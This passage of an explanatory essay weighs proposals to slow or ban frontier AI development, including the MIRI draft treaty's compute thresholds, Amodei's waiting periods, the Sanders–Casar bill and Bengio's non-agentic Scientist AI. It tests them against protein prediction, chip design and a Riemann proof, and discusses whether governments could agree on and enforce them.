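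*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect by tracking papers that cited earlier research. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy didn't affect. For example, if both groups published 100 papers a year before the policy, and afterwards the affected group published 125 while the other published 200, the affected group would be 37.5% short of the 200 expected if it had grown like the other group.

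American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Furman and colleagues found that the later recovery came mainly from researchers at elite American universities and those with partners abroad. Scientists with other sources of money or help worked around the limits, which was presumably harder for the rest.

This shows that even a partial restriction can slow a field considerably, at least for a few years. The policy came as a surprise, so scientists are less likely to have changed their plans in advance. But the estimate covers only American papers, and some of the missing work may have moved to other countries. It also doesn't measure how many of the missing papers would have led to a treatment, so nobody can use it to calculate how many patients had to wait longer for one.

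## Can a restriction be written that keeps the discoveries?

A restriction can keep most discoveries from narrow systems, but keeping those from frontier models is much harder. None of the proposals below aims to stop a program that predicts protein structures or designs a radio chip. Some would also have allowed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased frontier model, while the strictest could have delayed it for decades.

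### What the proposals would forbid

The shortest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. The note also praises innovative AI tools, which the institute's press release contrasts with superintelligence. But the ban itself contains no exemptions or measurable threshold, and the statement does not specify who would decide when to lift it.

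MIRI published a much more detailed plan a month later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
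- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, at the site. They can review all the code and data, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

People could keep using existing models but could train them further with at most 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They suggest lifting the ban once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI pursue the goals people intend, which might take decades. Meanwhile the treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

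In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies made a smaller request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter didn't propose forbidding anything. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one.

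In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown in AI progress, but not a halt to training. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer.

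Amodei (2026) added details on 30 November, ten days after the Riemann announcement, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

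The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait. The company also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January.

A bill unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar on 23 September would go much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

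The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, and the published versions differ. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted a version in which the AI must exceed human abilities across most domains. An AI that was as good as people at many kinds of office work, but no better, would be illegal under the first definition but not the second. Both versions also ban any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

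### Three discoveries as test cases

The table shows what would probably have happened to the three discoveries if each proposal had been in force before the work began.

| Proposal | Protein-structure predictor | AI-designed radio chip | Riemann proof with an unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, because the text doesn't settle whether a step towards superintelligence counts |
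| MIRI's draft treaty | Allowed if small, delayed if medium-sized, forbidden if large and not exempt | Allowed | Forbidden if it needs a new model above the limit, allowed with an older one |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amodei, September | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly delayed, but unclear for how long |
| Amodei, November | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once the model passes its safety checks |
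| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably allowed, but the summary doesn't define "advanced AI" | Probably allowed, for the same reason | Delayed by the pause, or forbidden if the model counts as superintelligence |

The treaty is the only proposal here with numbers that people can check against real systems. It would let anyone run a computing cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, and together they can do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A university group that trains a small network to imitate a radio-frequency simulator should be well below the lower limit.

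Protein predictors fall on both sides of the limits. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its best-known one, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. That is at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, so DeepMind would not have needed permission. But training ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the limit for a ban. EvolutionaryScale would have needed a medical exemption, even though the model is useless for most tasks outside biology.

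The treaty's effect on the Riemann proof depends on when the treaty starts. If it had started in late 2025, mathematicians could have kept using the models of that time, but nobody could have trained the stronger ones of 2026. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, had already taken about four times the permitted number of operations. Perhaps mathematicians could still have found the proof with older models, more attempts and better tools, because the treaty limits the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. NPR estimated that running the model for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost about $6 million to $10 million.

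A limit on training alone wouldn't delay the proof forever. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the Riemann proof needed a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after a little over four years, since 3⁴·² is about 100. The treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods. If progress in algorithms stopped too, a proof that needed such a model would have to wait until the ban ended.

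Amodei's waiting period would hinder mathematics much less, because it restricts what a company does with a new model rather than whether the model may exist. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for 41 days. With a 60-day wait, they could have done the whole project on a new model before Anthropic was allowed to use that model to build the next one.

The wait also slows AI development most when development is fastest. If a company needs 180 days to go from one model to the next, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If AI cuts those 180 days to 30, the same wait triples the cycle. Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen a 30-day cycle by only about half. In practice the delay would be smaller, since developers could keep working with older models while they waited.

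Permitted uses would be hard to tell from forbidden ones, because the same model can prove theorems and speed up training code, and a new theorem about optimisation might help with both. Somebody inside the company would have to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that the checks Amodei proposes would be strong enough. He reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He also worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the law without revealing much.

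### Keeping narrow systems and limiting general ones

The treaty and the Statement on Superintelligence are both meant to spare useful tools while stopping more powerful systems. One way to draw that line is by three properties: how independently a system acts, how many kinds of task it can handle, and how well it does them. A protein predictor can be far better than any person but only at one task, while a chatbot can handle many tasks but may need constant supervision. On this view, the main danger comes from a system that matches or surpasses the best people on all three at once, so a rule could target that combination and leave other systems alone.

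A restriction that exempts narrow programs would keep most of the engineering designs that people struggle to explain. Narrow programs designed the NASA antenna, the Princeton radio chips and the gravitational-wave detectors. AlphaEvolve is a borderline case because it relies on general language models.

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the idea that narrow systems would be enough. The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof both came from people working with Claude, a general-purpose model. A 2025 ban on training stronger general models would probably have delayed many of the 2026 results.

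It may be possible to train a powerful system on mathematics alone, much as AlphaZero trained on chess alone, with Lean checking its proofs. But a mathematician also has to choose useful definitions and intermediate results, and general models learned much about how to choose them from human writing. Nobody knows how far a system without that training could get.

Losing the proofs would matter little outside mathematics. Medicine is a harder problem for supporters of narrow systems. They could keep protein predictors and programs that suggest drugs, but Amodei's forecast relies on AI that can run whole research programmes across many fields, which is close to the combination of properties they want to forbid. A rule that allows only narrow systems would therefore probably give up most of the medical gain if his forecast is right, and much less if it is wrong.

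The 2026 results also help explain why someone might still want to limit general models. If models get better at mathematics and cybersecurity together, as Pachocki's account of OpenAI's models suggests, a company may be unable to train a general model that can prove major theorems but can't break into computers.

A company could still lock up such a model and let it output only Lean proofs. But the model would still be dangerous if somebody stole it or removed the restriction. People who think good security can prevent both should prefer a rule about uses. MIRI's treaty bans the training itself, on the assumption that the risk isn't worth taking.

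### An AI that answers questions but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has proposed a different line. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without being an *agent*, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would use these theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

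Bengio's design suits two of the three test cases well, because a system can predict a protein's shape or a metal pattern's effect on a signal without acting. An ordinary search program could then use these predictions to find a good design, much as existing programs use neural networks to score radio-chip layouts. If the system also stated its theories clearly, it might help people understand the result. Rewarding an agent only for passing Lean's checks does not particularly encourage this.

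Proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder, because someone or something has to pursue one approach, notice that it fails and try another. A mathematician could do this by asking the Scientist AI one question at a time. A simple program could also do it by repeatedly asking which intermediate result looks most promising, asking for a proof and checking it in Lean.

That program and the Scientist AI together would behave much like an agent, though a fairly safe one if they could only write proofs. The same loop could become dangerous if someone gave it a different goal and connected it to the internet. So a rule that allows non-agentic AI would also have to cover what people connect it to.

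The results of 2026 don't settle whether Bengio's approach would be good enough for mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that agents can produce major proofs, but not that agents are necessary. A better test would give a non-agentic system and an agent the same unsolved problems, computing power and amount of human help.

### What mathematicians asked for

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematics community, according to NPR. One of them, James Maynard, said the episode could have demonstrated "the power of collaboration between humans and AI", but he blamed the people involved for turning it into a "scrappy, messy battle". He objected to how OpenAI and others had behaved, not to the use of AI in mathematics.

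OpenAI announced an independent mathematics advisory group on 21 September. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. The group helps the company review and share new results, but OpenAI said the group would not advise on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". About two weeks later the company released hundreds of results at once. Advice on presentation can make each result easier to read, but OpenAI still decides how quickly the backlog grows.

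Mathematicians could ask for more, such as an agreement that a company will give outside experts a few weeks to write a readable account of a major proof before publishing it. This would cause little delay if the work went as quickly as the shortening of the Riemann proof. Some results would take much longer, so the agreement would need a time limit. It would protect mathematicians from a flood of unreadable proofs, but it would not protect against a dangerous model, because the company would already have the model.

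### Would governments agree?

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations on 22 September that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States would encourage superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill was also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

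But the government has already held back some models. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it after officials identified similar capabilities. Such release limits wouldn't necessarily prevent an employee from using an unreleased model to prove a theorem.

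A stronger objection is that one country or company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as increasingly convinced that a slowdown may be necessary, but unable to slow down unless their competitors do too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States paused for two years, its companies could spend the last 18 months behind. Patients would bear the full delay to American research in return for much less than two years of added safety.

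Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason disappears if every country takes part, so Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Zvi also thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make the first reason weaker than Amodei suggests.

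An agreement with China looked difficult in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump replied to Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", while China called it a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei called for cooperation while also supporting restrictions on the chips China can buy. Since then, the two countries have set up a hotline for AI incidents. They could build on it, though letting each other's inspectors approve training runs would go much further.

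### Could anyone enforce it?

Even if every government signed, some might cheat. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could catch them because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would have to find the existing chips, track new ones and ban unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100s. They would also have to make sure that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers weren't secretly working on forbidden methods.

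This would become much harder if algorithms kept improving. At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could then train it in about two weeks. To keep the treaty enforceable, governments would have to stop most research on better algorithms.

Those limits on research are also the part of the treaty most likely to block harmless discoveries. A more efficient way to train a network that designs radio chips might also make it cheaper to train a language model. Scher and colleagues want the limits to be narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the limits may have to be fairly broad within it. Officials could approve harmless work case by case, which would avoid some losses but add delays.

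Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. Amodei's waiting period would need far less surveillance of the public, because evaluators would mainly watch the companies that build frontier models. But a secret project with no evaluators inside could ignore the waiting period.
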